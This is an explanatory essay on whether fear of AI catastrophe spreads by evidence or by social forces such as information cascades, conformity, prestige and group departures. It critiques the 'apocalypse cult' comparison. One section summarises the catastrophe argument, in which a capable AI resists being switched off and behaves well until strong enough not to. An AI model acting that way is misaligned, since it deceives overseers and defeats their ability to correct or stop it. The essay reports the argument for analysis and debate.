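# Is concern about AI catastrophe spread by social forces or by evidence?

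## What is claimed when concern about AI is called a cult or a contagion?

AI catastrophe, also called existential risk from AI, means that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control. Some researchers, executives and campaigners think this is likely enough to warrant action now. Some critics reply that the fear spreads the way religions and panics do, through recruitment, group norms and identity, and that its spread depends little on the quality of the arguments. People who hold the fear give similar social explanations for why others dismiss it.

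In April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Nobody was hurt, and police soon arrested a 20-year-old suspect. The suspect had recently written that he feared AI would lead to human extinction, according to Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026). He had also named as an influence Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will die. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. On the day of the attack, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted a photograph of Charles Manson and wrote that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" bear moral and legal responsibility for their followers' violence. Yudkowsky answered that "only law can prevent extinction". Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion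 propelling the AI race?* found that people working on AI safety overwhelmingly denounced the attack.

Andreessen had already made the charge at more length in a June 2023 essay for a16z, his investment firm. He argued that every technology that matters sets off a moral panic, "a social contagion" that convinces people the new thing will destroy the world. He quoted Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation after which everything will be different, and inserted references to AI in square brackets. He accused professional AI safety researchers of being "paid to be doomers". He also argued against the danger itself, saying that AI is code, and code is not alive, so it will no more want to kill anyone than a toaster will. But he granted that a moral panic can form around a legitimate concern.

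By September 2026 the same language had reached American television. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, spoke of "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult" that had taken over the minds of AI researchers. Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026), a sympathetic piece in a conservative outlet, reports his argument that the technology cannot have prompted the prophecies because they began in the early 2000s, "since before AI was a thing".

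### What the concerned believe, and who disagrees

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) outlines the argument behind the fear in order to criticise it, drawing on Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Companies are trying to build AI as versatile as the human mind. Such a system might improve itself at an accelerating rate and far surpass human ability. Even a slight difference between its goals and what people want is dangerous, because almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this instrumental convergence. Bostrom's example is a paperclip-making system that uses up the Earth's resources, humans included, because its goal sets no limit. A system that understood its situation might also behave well until it was strong enough to do otherwise.

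The argument does not require a machine to be alive or hostile. A chess program is not alive, but it still works toward checkmate, so the toaster comparison does not quite rebut the argument. The argument's steps may still fail for other reasons, and many people think they do.

Three camps disagree about AI catastrophe. The concerned, whom opponents call "doomers", think it is probable enough to call for action now. Sceptics think the probability is negligible or the idea is confused. Accelerationists want AI developed faster and regard the warnings as harmful. Some of them call their movement "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. According to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, they find the arguments for caution unscientific and too pessimistic. The last two camps overlap, and Andreessen belongs to both.

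### From a few writers to company heads

The best-known early popular writing on superhuman machines was hopeful. In books published from 1988 onwards, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil promised that people would copy their minds into computers and live for ever. Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2000 that the "singularity", the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence, would be a good thing that people should help bring about. But worry also reached lawmakers early. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the scholar of religion Geraci (2010) records that concern about hyperintelligent machines entered the debate over a US nanotechnology act of 2003 and appeared in the final bill.

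In 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a web forum devoted to reasoning well, and a circle of self-described rationalists formed around it. Effective altruism, a movement that applies similar ways of thinking to charity, grew up at the same time. Much of the AI safety community, the network of researchers, forums, funders, training programmes and campaigners working to prevent AI catastrophe, came out of these two groups. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. AI companies also drew on the same circle. Altman has said Yudkowsky played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI, and researchers who thought OpenAI was too careless about safety left and founded Anthropic, with money from backers close to effective altruism.

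After that, people with more standing began to give warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that his worst fears were that the industry would do significant harm to the world. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, lists Altman's testimony alongside similar statements by Elon Musk and a call from Anthropic to slow AI development worldwide. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

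In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and posted that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that within a decade above 10 per cent, and Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that the figure was "not unreasonable". The science writer Philip Ball, a sceptic, finds the uproar odd. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* he points out that Coxon and Hubinger were repeating what Bostrom and others had said for years. He suggests two possible causes of the uproar, growing unease about how fast AI is advancing and a press that treats anyone inside the industry as an authority. Unease about the pace of AI is a reaction to something in the world that bears on the claim, whereas people deferring to insiders might have reacted the same way whatever the pace.

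### Three claims inside one comparison

Andreessen's phrase combines three accusations that people seldom separate. "Apocalypse" is about the content of the belief, "cult" is about what the group does for its members, and "proselytizers" is about how the belief spreads.

Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, argues that popular books on robotics share three elements with early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. The first is alienation within the world, which in these books comes from having a body that learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. The second is the desire for a heavenly new world, which is now cyberspace. The third is the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies, which is now achieved by uploading the mind. Geraci also finds a counterpart to the resurrection of the dead, since Moravec and Kurzweil expected future computers to simulate people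 who had died. In these books evolution, rather than God, guarantees the outcome. Geraci supports the cultural explanation with a comparison to Japan, so it does not rest on analogy alone. Shinto priests there performed rites when factory robots were introduced, religion shaped the reception of the same technology differently, and popular robotics books do not show a comparable desire for salvation.

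Moravec and Kurzweil were optimists, which makes this argument awkward to use against people who are concerned about AI. Moravec thought that antisocial software would sell poorly and so disappear from the market. The "Apocalyptic AI" that Geraci describes is a doctrine of salvation. In a later book excerpt published by ThePrint, he reserves "apocalyptic" for stories in which the end of this world opens the way to a better one that cures believers' alienation. He calls Hollywood films that merely end the world "eschatological", meaning about last things. By that standard, the bare claim that everyone will die is not apocalyptic.

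Thelot's comparison has the same problem. It sets out a millenarian template in six steps (a soiled world, a prophecy, a tribulation, a threat to survival, a saving intervention, a utopia) and fits the AI story to each. But the beliefs it matches to these steps belong to different people. Kurzweil's readers hope for release from the mortal body and a final utopia, while people concerned about AI want to prevent the threat to survival. In Thelot's account the cataclysm is "necessary for the arrival of paradise", which is nearly the opposite of what someone campaigning to stop it believes. The text Andreessen adds in square brackets has the same weakness. The pattern ends with a purified world, and the closest match he offers is a world with AI bans.

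Still, Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, told Religion News Service that many AI safety advocates expect AI either to kill everyone or to make us "immortal superbeings without material scarcity". The likeness to religion is real for people who hold this view, but weaker for those who expect only the harm.

A belief may meet the same needs as religion, whatever the belief is about. Geraci borrows the term "authentic fake" from the historian of religions David Chidester to describe practices that are fraudulent as religion but still give people a sense of transcendence, a meaning for human activity, and a community. Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, argues in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that people in tech recycle religious patterns because humans evolved those patterns to handle anxiety about mortality and the future. His examples are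 vivid but extreme. One is Way of the Future, a church that a former Google engineer registered for the worship of an AI godhead. Another is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong about a future AI that punishes everyone who failed to help build it; Yudkowsky banned discussion of it. Neither is much evidence about ordinary people who read Bostrom and started to worry.

Personal testimony comes closer. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, who left evangelical Christianity and took up transhumanism (the project of overcoming the limits of body and lifespan through technology), says that it filled "a religion-shaped hole". This is one person's account, and it describes hope about technology rather than concern about catastrophe, but it does show that a belief about technology can take the place of religion.

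**Transmission.** The remaining claim, and the only one of the three about how the belief travels, is that concern about AI spreads as religions do. The religion literature makes this claim more confidently than its evidence warrants. Geraci traces how Moravec's and Kurzweil's ideas spread through science fiction, a *Rolling Stone* profile, government conferences and Singularity University, a California training institute that drew more than 1,200 applicants for its first 40 graduate places. He also found that 30 per cent of the robotics hobbyists he surveyed had read at least one of the books. This evidence shows that people were exposed to the ideas, but not that they believed them. Most contributors to an engineering magazine's 2008 special issue on the singularity thought the event remote or impossible. Nor is spreading through popular media particular to religions, since plate tectonics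 also reached the public through popular books and magazines.

A belief can resemble religious doctrine and meet the needs that religion meets without spreading as religions do. An engineer working alone might read the argument for instrumental convergence, check it, find no error, and change jobs because of it. Her conclusion may recall the Book of Revelation, and the new job may give her life a purpose it lacked, but nobody converted her. A belief can also spread as religions do without resembling one, as when campaigners go door to door to persuade people about drains. Whether concern about AI wins converts as churches do is therefore a question for research on religious conversion, and comparing the concern with scripture won't answer it.

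### A charge that reaches both sides

Torres thinks Andreessen belongs to the same religion as the people he criticises. In 2023, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which holds that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Torres calls the bundle a "secular religion" large enough to contain a "clash of eschatologies". Many effective altruists think society is not yet ready for superintelligence, while accelerationists think it is, but Torres says both ultimately want a civilisation spread across the galaxies. Epstein describes skirmishes between sects or denominations, and adds that "they really want to convert us all".

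Andreessen's own prose gives this some support. The Immanent Frame's *beginning the intelligence age* (2026) describes "a creedal note" in his manifesto, which repeats "we believe", and a prophetic tone in announcements of the coming age of intelligence generally.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, calls the TESCREAL grouping highly polemical and says that it ignores the many strands of AI's history that do not fit. Brennan objects that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, a very different forecast from extinction or immortality. But Brennan also allows that the groups resemble each other, and compares their hostility to that between different kinds of Lutherans.

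If Torres is even half right, the religion comparison fits both camps, so Andreessen and Sankar cannot use it to favour one over the other. Torres also believes that any attempt to realise the techno-utopian vision would end in human extinction. One of the most prominent people to make the comparison therefore expects something very like what the supposed believers expect, though by another route.

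### An argument from resemblance, and the replies

Thelot argues that because the AI story follows the old pattern, policymakers need not worry much about the warnings, which are chiefly of interest for the ancient fears they revive. The essay does not explain why the resemblance justifies dismissing the warnings. An undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies tried to explain this in *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay for a contest on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

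The argument starts from the failure of every past prediction that the world would soon end. Anyone who makes a new one must therefore show how it differs from those and why the difference makes it credible. Evangelical predictions fail this test because they rest on scripture, which has no record of accurate forecasting. Climate science passes, since an assessment of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000 found that all of them correctly projected warming and that ten matched the observed rate. Climate scientists also extrapolate from a process that is already visible, whereas evangelicals expect history to end abruptly.

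The student argues that AI warnings fall on the evangelical side. The warnings also predict a sudden break, and the literature around them promises immortal bodies and a virtual heaven. The field's forecasts have been poor. A 1973 British government report found researchers disappointed with 25 years of work, and Japan's Fifth Generation project, launched in 1981 with about $850 million, ended in 1992 "with a whimper". The student therefore concludes that the philosopher Toby Ord is not justified in ranking AI above climate change as a risk. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 10 per cent for AI and 0.1 per cent for climate change. The student is 95 per cent sure of the parallel with religion but unsure how much it should count, and still worries that profit-maximising software could gradually take over the running of the economy.

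Commenters first objected to the comparison with climate. One who had worked on climate for almost ten years wrote that environmentalism has its own well-studied apocalyptic streak. This commenter added that in both fields many intermediate predictions had come true but the ultimate disaster had not happened, so it was inconsistent to discount only AI. The student replied that an apocalyptic tone was harmless by itself and that the problem was specifically religious motifs, such as virtual heavens.

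Another commenter pointed out that the failures in the essay dated from the 1970s to the 1990s, and that more recent forecasts had underestimated progress. A program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and results on machine-learning benchmarks had improved faster than forecasters expected. The student had not known of these cases and agreed that they made AI risk somewhat more credible.

That concession shows that the argument depends more on the accuracy of past predictions than on the resemblance to religion. New facts about forecasting accuracy changed the author's view, though the parallels with the heavens and angelic bodies remained the same. The resemblance serves mainly to decide which past predictions an AI warning should be compared with, and that comparison matters less once AI predictions have a record of their own. The record the essay cites also shows machines arriving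 later than predicted. This is a reason to doubt anyone's dates, but it provides little evidence about what a very capable machine would do.

Two more replies apply beyond this essay. One commenter imagined a hypochondriac who is obsessed with lung cancer, quits smoking, and dies in a car crash without a seatbelt. The obsession was unhealthy, but smoking does cause lung cancer. Another pointed out that a scientist first proposed the greenhouse effect in 1824, long before temperatures began to rise. This also answers Sankar, because a warning that comes before the thing it warns about may be either prophecy or theory, and we can't tell which from its date alone.

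### Social explanation and truth-tracking

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) is more careful than most. It treats nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and AI as successive visions of technological doom, remarks that demand for such visions seems to exceed supply, and looks for a common social pattern behind them. It also grants that each prediction has its own reasoning and must be evaluated separately. This is a social explanation in the strict sense, because it accounts for why people hold a belief in a way that would work equally well whether the belief were true or false. Few people would conclude that nuclear weapons are harmless because nuclear war is on Palladium's list.

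The contrasting idea is truth-tracking. A way of forming beliefs tracks the truth if it tends to produce a belief when that belief is true and not when it is false. For example, looking out of the window tracks the truth about whether it is raining, while adopting your friends' beliefs about it tracks the truth only as well as your friends do.

Showing that people got a belief from others does little to settle whether evidence explains it. Most people who believe that asbestos causes cancer heard it from a teacher, a builder or the news, and have never read a study of it. Many children believe that swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach for seven years, and they also heard that from people they trusted. But the asbestos belief traces back to doctors who counted deaths among asbestos workers and would have reported something else had there been no deaths. The gum belief doesn't trace back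 to anyone who checked. Both beliefs are socially acquired, but only the gum belief has a social explanation in the strict sense, because a full explanation of the asbestos belief includes the deaths.

Philosophers disagree about how far a purely social cause discredits a belief. That question arises for AI only after someone has traced people's views back to their sources and shown that the cause is purely social. A viewer who began to fear AI catastrophe after seeing Hinton on *Newsnight* and a reader who stopped fearing it after reading Andreessen's essay each took a view from another person. In both cases, someone would need to find out whether Hinton or Andreessen would have said something different if the facts had been different.

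## How can a belief spread whether or not it is true?

Economists, anthropologists and psychologists have described several ways a belief can spread whether or not it is true. Writers in the AI safety community have added a few more, sometimes based on their own bad experiences. Few of these mechanisms require people to be stupid or dishonest, and most can spread true beliefs as well as false ones. Finding that one of them had spread concern about AI would mainly mean that the number of people who share the concern is weaker evidence that it is justified.

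### Information cascades

An information cascade occurs when people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that rational people can do this even if they don't care about fitting in.

In their simplest model, people decide one at a time whether to adopt something, and at the outset adopting is as likely to be right as wrong. Each person gets a private signal about which choice is right, and in this example the signal is correct 70 per cent of the time. Each person also sees what everyone before them chose, but not the signals behind those choices. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

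Ann goes first and follows her signal, so Ben can work out her signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees with hers, he does what she did. If it disagrees, the two cancel and he tosses the coin. Suppose Ann and Ben both adopt, and Cara, who is next, has a signal against adopting. Her signal cancels Ann's favourable one, which leaves only Ben's choice to guide her. His choice is weak evidence for adopting, because he may have had an unfavourable signal and tossed the coin. By Bayes' rule, Cara should think adopting is right with a probability of about 57 per cent, so she adopts despite her own signal.

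Dan, who chooses next, knows that Cara would have adopted whatever her signal was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was, and he adopts too, as does everyone after him. Even if ten thousand people adopted, their choices would provide no more information than Ann's and Ben's did.

The model also shows how often the whole queue goes wrong. Suppose adopting is the right choice. Ann and Ben both choose wrongly with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195, because Ann's signal must be wrong, and Ben must either get a wrong signal too or get a correct one and lose the toss. They both choose correctly with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595. In the remaining 21 per cent of cases they split, and Cara and Dan choose as if nobody had gone before them. The share of cascades that are wrong is therefore 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25 per cent.

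One person following a single signal would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, and a queue of any length is only slightly more accurate. If eleven people had pooled their signals and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong about 8 per cent of the time.

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in a laboratory in 1997. Each volunteer privately saw one ball drawn, heard the earlier guesses, and then guessed which of two urns the ball had come from. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where one was possible. In *Cascade Effects*, Neill treats this as a clear case of an informational cascade, distinct from reputational cascades, in which people go along with others to protect their standing.

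A cascade about AI might start when a few respected researchers announce that they are worried. A colleague finds the arguments weak but reasons that the researchers have probably noticed something she hasn't, so she signs the next open letter. Observers then count her as one more worried expert. In a department where the first few professors say they aren't worried, the same reasoning would lead others to say the same.

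Bikhchandani and colleagues also consider a queue in which people can see one another's signals, not just their choices. In that version, a long enough run of contrary signals changes people's choices. The AI safety community publishes its reasons at great length, which ought to give some protection against copying a mistake, provided that people read them. Signatures, job changes and probability estimates given without reasons are more like the choices in the original model.

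Cascades are also fragile because they rest on little information, so a modest piece of public news can reverse one. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a bandwagon people join out of fear of punishment or a taste for conformity instead gets sturdier the longer it lasts. This difference offers a rough test. If concern about AI were a cascade, good public evidence against it should make it collapse quickly. If it outlasted such evidence, social pressure would be a more likely explanation. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a later survey of the theory, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues stress that learning from others can pool information efficiently as well as block it.

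A related error can occur even when people don't form their beliefs one after another. *A potential problem with group epistemics*, whose worked example is a claim about artificial general intelligence, describes people who learn from one another's beliefs and forget that those beliefs rest on some of the same evidence. Suppose Alice gives a claim a 1 per cent chance, and then an essay appears that should double the odds, to about 2 per cent. If ten friends tell her that the essay persuaded them, and she counts each friend as separate evidence of the same strength, she ends up at 91 per cent. If her friends had all read an equally strong dismissive essay instead, the same mistake would shift her odds just as far the other way.

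### Majorities and prestigious people

People also copy others without doing any of this arithmetic. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who built some of the first mathematical models of cultural evolution, studied what they called conformist transmission, in which people adopt the majority view more often than its share of the population would predict. In a simple version, each newcomer asks three people at random and believes whatever most of them say. If 60 per cent of the population hold a view, at least two of the three will hold it 64.8 per cent of the time. The share of newcomers who adopt it rises to about 72 per cent in the next set and 80 per cent in the one after. A view that starts at 40 per cent shrinks at the same rate, and whether a view is true doesn't affect the result.

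Still, copying the majority is often a good policy. If most people have checked something for themselves, even badly, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. The policy fails when the majority got its view by copying too.

In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of their answers followed the actors. This shows that a majority can influence people even when anyone can see that it is wrong, but not that people copy majorities disproportionately, which the model assumes.

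Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed in 2001 that people also copy those to whom others already defer. Skill is hard to judge directly, but it is easy to see who gets attention. Henrich later tested the idea on three- and four-year-olds with Maciej Chudek and other colleagues. The children saw bystanders watch one adult for ten seconds and ignore another. The odds that a child would learn from the watched adult were more than twice the odds for the ignored one. But an adult whom bystanders had watched handling objects gained influence only over how the children used objects, not over which foods they chose.

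With AI, the majority that matters is the one among the people someone meets. Someone who moves into a shared house where four of the five residents are concerned about AI will mostly hear concern, even if hardly anyone else in the city has thought about the question. A new employee at a company full of accelerationists will mostly hear the opposite view. With prestige, as with the children, the question is whether expertise in one domain carries over to another. Hinton's standing comes from his work on neural networks, and people who defer to him on AI catastrophe assume that this expertise extends to what such systems would do to a society. It may well do so partly. Andreessen's standing comes from software and investing, which are further from that question.

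### The advantage of frightening content

Ignoring a real leopard can be fatal, which is far worse than wasting a little energy running from an imaginary one. So it would be unsurprising if people paid attention to warnings more readily than to good news and passed them on more accurately.

Keely Bebbington, Nicolas Fay and colleagues tested this in 2017 with a version of the game of telephone. They arranged 368 people in 92 chains of four. The first person in each chain read a story that mixed good, bad and ambiguous events, then retold it for the next person, and so on down the chain. Bad events survived the retelling better than good ones. People also tended to retell the ambiguous events as bad ones.

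In an experiment by Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues, information about the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial agent passed through chains of ten people. The messages got shorter and less accurate, but people passed on their impression of the danger much more faithfully, because they changed the message to fit what they already thought. In computer simulations of this process, small initial leanings became more extreme. A chain of anxious people would therefore exaggerate a danger, while a chain of relaxed people might understate it.

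Human extinction is about as threatening as a message can get, so the telephone experiments suggest that people will keep repeating "AI could kill everyone" and drop the conditions and probabilities that came with it. But a preference for threats can't explain why some frightening ideas spread and others don't. Palladium lists several that never alarmed the general public, including bioengineered pandemics and "gray goo", self-copying nanomachines that consume everything. The preference also doesn't explain why Moravec and Kurzweil found readers for books promising immortality.

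### Identity and meaning

According to *Changing Minds* (2026), scientists and programmers tend to assume that people revise their beliefs to fit new evidence. This assumption holds fairly well for beliefs in which nobody has an emotional stake, but it fails for beliefs that mark membership of a group, because giving up the belief can mean giving up the group. The prospect of losing the group might explain why someone whose friends and salary come from AI safety stays concerned, but it does less to explain how they became concerned before they had either.

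A mathematician and computer scientist who once thought AI safety would make a good career later blamed three biases for that belief. The most personal was a wish for meaning. The writer said that people with those skills can already expect money, fun and respect, so the only thing left to want is cosmic significance, which work on existential risk promises.

The other two biases the writer describes concern language and numbers. "Self-driving car" suggests a driver with good judgement, whereas "pre-driven car" suggests a machine that follows its makers' rules and fails clumsily in situations they did not foresee. The writer tried rewording arguments about AI risk in the second kind of language and found none that stayed convincing. People also write the number of possible future lives as a power of ten but probabilities as percentages, so a probability with thirty zeros after the decimal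 point looks absurd and nobody proposes one. The writer thought there was a good case for putting the chance that AI safety work is effective below 10⁻⁵⁰.

The admission about motive is a good reason for anyone in the same position to recheck their reasoning. The other two points are weaker. A chess program beats its opponent whether or not we say it wants to win. Engineers train a modern language model on data rather than writing its rules by hand, and they often cannot say why it gives a particular answer. The chance that the writer's reasoning contains a mistake is also vastly larger than 10⁻⁵⁰.

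The other account comes from Valentine, who in 2012 co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. He left in 2018, and says he realised in 2020 that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". In a post for LessWrong readers who felt trapped in the same way, he described a person who carries old pain that they can't bear to feel. Thinking hard about AI masks the pain with a sense of urgency, and the relief makes the thinking habitual. Meanwhile the body stays ready for an emergency that no sudden action could fix. People in this state alarm one another, and in his view the ideas that keep them alarmed are the ones that spread. He insisted that he was not calling AI risk unreal.

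Some readers recognised themselves in the description, including one who wrote that much of their social security had once depended on being the sort of person who agonises about AI strategy. Another said it did not match their experience at all, and that they still expected AI to wipe out humanity. A third imagined someone locked in a room with a five-digit combination lock, no water and a few days to live, who would be in real danger even though panic would not help. Another complained that one could say the same of any passion, including a baseball fan's.

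One commenter proposed a list of signs that people could check themselves against, to produce some statistics. Without those statistics, the two accounts show that fear of AI can meet a need for significance or distraction, but not how many concerned people this describes. Discovering that a belief met an emotional need evidently doesn't settle what to think afterwards, since the mathematician became much more sceptical about the risk while Valentine still thought there was a real problem to deal with.

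### When moderates leave

A group can become more extreme without any member changing their mind. In a 2007 post, *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky compared this to the way physicists cool a trapped gas by letting the fastest atoms escape. Those atoms carry more energy than average, so the remaining gas is colder. Yudkowsky suggested that when a group suffers a shock, such as a failed prophecy or a scandal about its founder, the members with the most doubts leave first, so those who remain are more convinced on average.

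Suppose five members of a group give AI catastrophe a probability of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. Their average is 50. If the person at 10 leaves, the average rises to 60, and if the person at 30 follows, it rises to 70, though nobody has changed their mind. The member at 50 is now the least worried person left and hears no objections from anyone. At that point people may start to change their minds.

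The usual explanation for groups that grow more fervent after a setback is cognitive dissonance. People who have given away their property in expectation of a flying saucer can't bear to have been wrong, so they believe more strongly. Yudkowsky's alternative doesn't require anyone to believe more strongly, but his evidence is anecdotal. He cites a member who walked out of a saucer cult as soon as the saucer failed to land, the split among Ayn Rand's followers after her affair with one of them came out, and a transhumanist mailing list that moved to the political left after a few members insulted the libertarians until they quit or fell silent. The saucer cult example comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a classic study now in dispute. By November 2025, LessWrong readers were discussing a critique that set out to debunk it.

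Departures can raise or lower a group's average level of concern. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, Hinton left Google, and Coxon left Anthropic. Each departure probably lowered the average concern among the remaining employees a little, though none of them had heard a new argument. The AI safety community presumably loses doubters like the mathematician, which raises its average. Surveys that only compare a group's average from one year to the next cannot detect this effect. To detect it, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, including those who leave.

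### Arguments accumulate on one side

People tend to look for arguments for what they already think, and a large community can find many of them. Suppose the evidence on a question is evenly balanced, with forty good arguments to be found on each side, but a hundred people work on one side and five on the other. After some years, the larger group might have found thirty arguments and developed each with vivid examples and replies to the standard objections, while the five critics have three rough ones. A newcomer who reads everything and weighs it fairly will agree with the larger group, because most of the critics' best arguments have not been found yet.

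The newcomer has reasoned correctly, but would be wrong to treat these arguments as a random sample of those that exist. A better question is how many good arguments such a large group would have found if its view were false. But how much effort people put into developing a view can also depend on whether it is true. Far more people work out the details of evolution than of its rivals, mainly because evolution is right.

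Listeners also select themselves, as some effective altruists have described, using AI safety as one example. Suppose the case for a belief takes five rounds of objection and reply, and in each round 30 per cent of the remaining audience find the reply unconvincing and drop out. Of a thousand people who begin, 240 hear the final round and 168 accept it. About 70 per cent of those who hear the whole case therefore believe it, compared with about 17 per cent of those who started. The believers will also notice that most people accept any given step. Because the sceptics dropped out at different points, each sceptic's objection looks like one that the group answered long ago.

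A difficult physics course could produce the same numbers, because students may drop out when they find correct material too hard. Agreement among the people who know an argument best is therefore weak evidence until someone finds out why the others left. Researchers could pay a random sample of people to sit through the entire case, then ask them what they think.

### A general theory of technological doom

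These mechanisms could act on beliefs about anything. In his Palladium essay on recurring apocalypses, Ben Landau-Taylor tries to explain more specifically why Western publics have feared one technological catastrophe after another for a century.

He describes a recurring sequence. Intellectuals work out that some process would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their logic is usually sound given their assumptions. Some of them then describe vividly how it would happen within a decade or two. This requires looser assumptions, which the careful ones still state. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the description but leave out the caveats. The public waits twenty or thirty years and then loses interest, even though no one has refuted the original argument.

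In Victorian Britain, intellectuals worried about the "coal question", the prospect that industry would exhaust its only fuel, but the public took almost no notice. Landau-Taylor finds no popular fear of technological apocalypse until the First World War, after which it suddenly became widespread. If he is right, an innate preference for threatening news can't fully explain why such fears spread, since the Victorians presumably had that preference too.

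His clearest prediction is that the fear will fade. He dates the popular fear of AI from the arrival of chatbots such as ChatGPT in 2022, so interest should die away between about 2042 and 2052. This can't be checked soon, and the precedents don't fit it neatly. The Breakthrough Institute's *After Revelatory Environmentalism* is at least as critical of environmental prophecy as Palladium, but it emphasizes how well such prophecy survives its failures, quoting the critic Frank Kermode's remark that apocalypse "can be disconfirmed without being discredited".

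The account also doesn't explain well why some fears catch on and others don't. Landau-Taylor says that gray goo and engineered pandemics stayed niche partly because they fit less neatly with the idea of industrial civilisation dying of its own hubris. But gray goo, in which machines escape their inventors and consume the planet, seems to fit that idea well. His other reason is that the most competent activists chose to push different causes. That may be true, but one could give the same explanation for any idea that failed to spread.

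Landau-Taylor lists apocalypses that never came, but any list of predicted extinctions would contain only failures, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction. Predictions of lesser disasters are a fairer test, and their record is mixed. Some writers between the wars foresaw the mass bombing of cities but were wrong that civilisation would end. Landau-Taylor includes pollution on his list and credits industry with solving it. But he also mentions that most wealthy countries mandated the clean-up during the 1970s, and governments rarely do that unless people are alarmed. Some of the catastrophes on his list may have been averted partly because people believed the warnings.

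Landau-Taylor says his theory leaves room for a correct warning, since he accepts that technology may one day destroy civilisation. But a correct warning would pass through the same early stages as a false one. Specialists would describe the danger, somebody would dramatise it, and journalists would leave out the caveats. The theory offers no way to recognise a true alarm while there is still time to act on it.

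His specific case against the AI warnings is that the people behind them leap from "possible in principle" to "soon". This criticizes their evidence, and it would be just as strong or weak if no earlier scare had ever happened. He supports it with examples of forecasters admitting to unrealistic assumptions, and he remarks that careful hedging keeps such people from ever being publicly wrong. The complaint about hedging is fair for some forecasters but fits *AI 2027* less well. *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, with median estimates from 2028 to 2032, so its forecast can be judged fairly soon.

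### Are ideas copied at all?

Many of these explanations use the language of memes. A meme is an idea viewed as something people copy from one another, somewhat as organisms pass on genes, with some ideas copied more successfully than others. Jan Kulveit writes in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* that for ideas to evolve this way, they must vary, some variants must do better than others, and the variants must pass from person to person. Kulveit is himself concerned about AI catastrophe, and he also uses this approach to explain successionism, the view that replacing humanity with AI would be good, deserved or inevitable.

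The standard objection is that people often judge a belief's "fitness" only after seeing whether it spread, so their explanation would fit either outcome and doesn't show why one happened. Someone might say that concern about AI spread because it is a fit meme, since it is frightening, flattering to clever people and hard to disprove. If it had stayed on a few mailing lists, the same person could have called it an unfit meme because it is abstract and depressing and gives most people nothing to do.

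The solution is to name the relevant feature before measuring what spreads. Kulveit suggests that recipes for Black Forest cake may now spread better if the cake photographs well. To test this, one could have strangers rate photographs of fifty cakes and then count how often people share each recipe.

His title refers to a more serious example. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return and drive out the British. They killed about 400,000 cattle, and some 40,000 people starved. The prophecy spread fast and then vanished, so whether it counts as fit depends on when one looks. But Kulveit has a reason for calling it unfit that doesn't depend on hindsight, which is that a belief that ruins the people who hold it soon runs out of carriers, like a very deadly virus. He fears that this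 limit would disappear if AI systems began passing ideas among themselves. One commenter replied that the same argument would apply to the Xhosa, because most of the world's ideas have never needed Xhosa brains, yet the Xhosa now number more than nine million. The limit rules out very few human beliefs. Concern about AI distresses some people but doesn't kill them, and neither does indifference to it.

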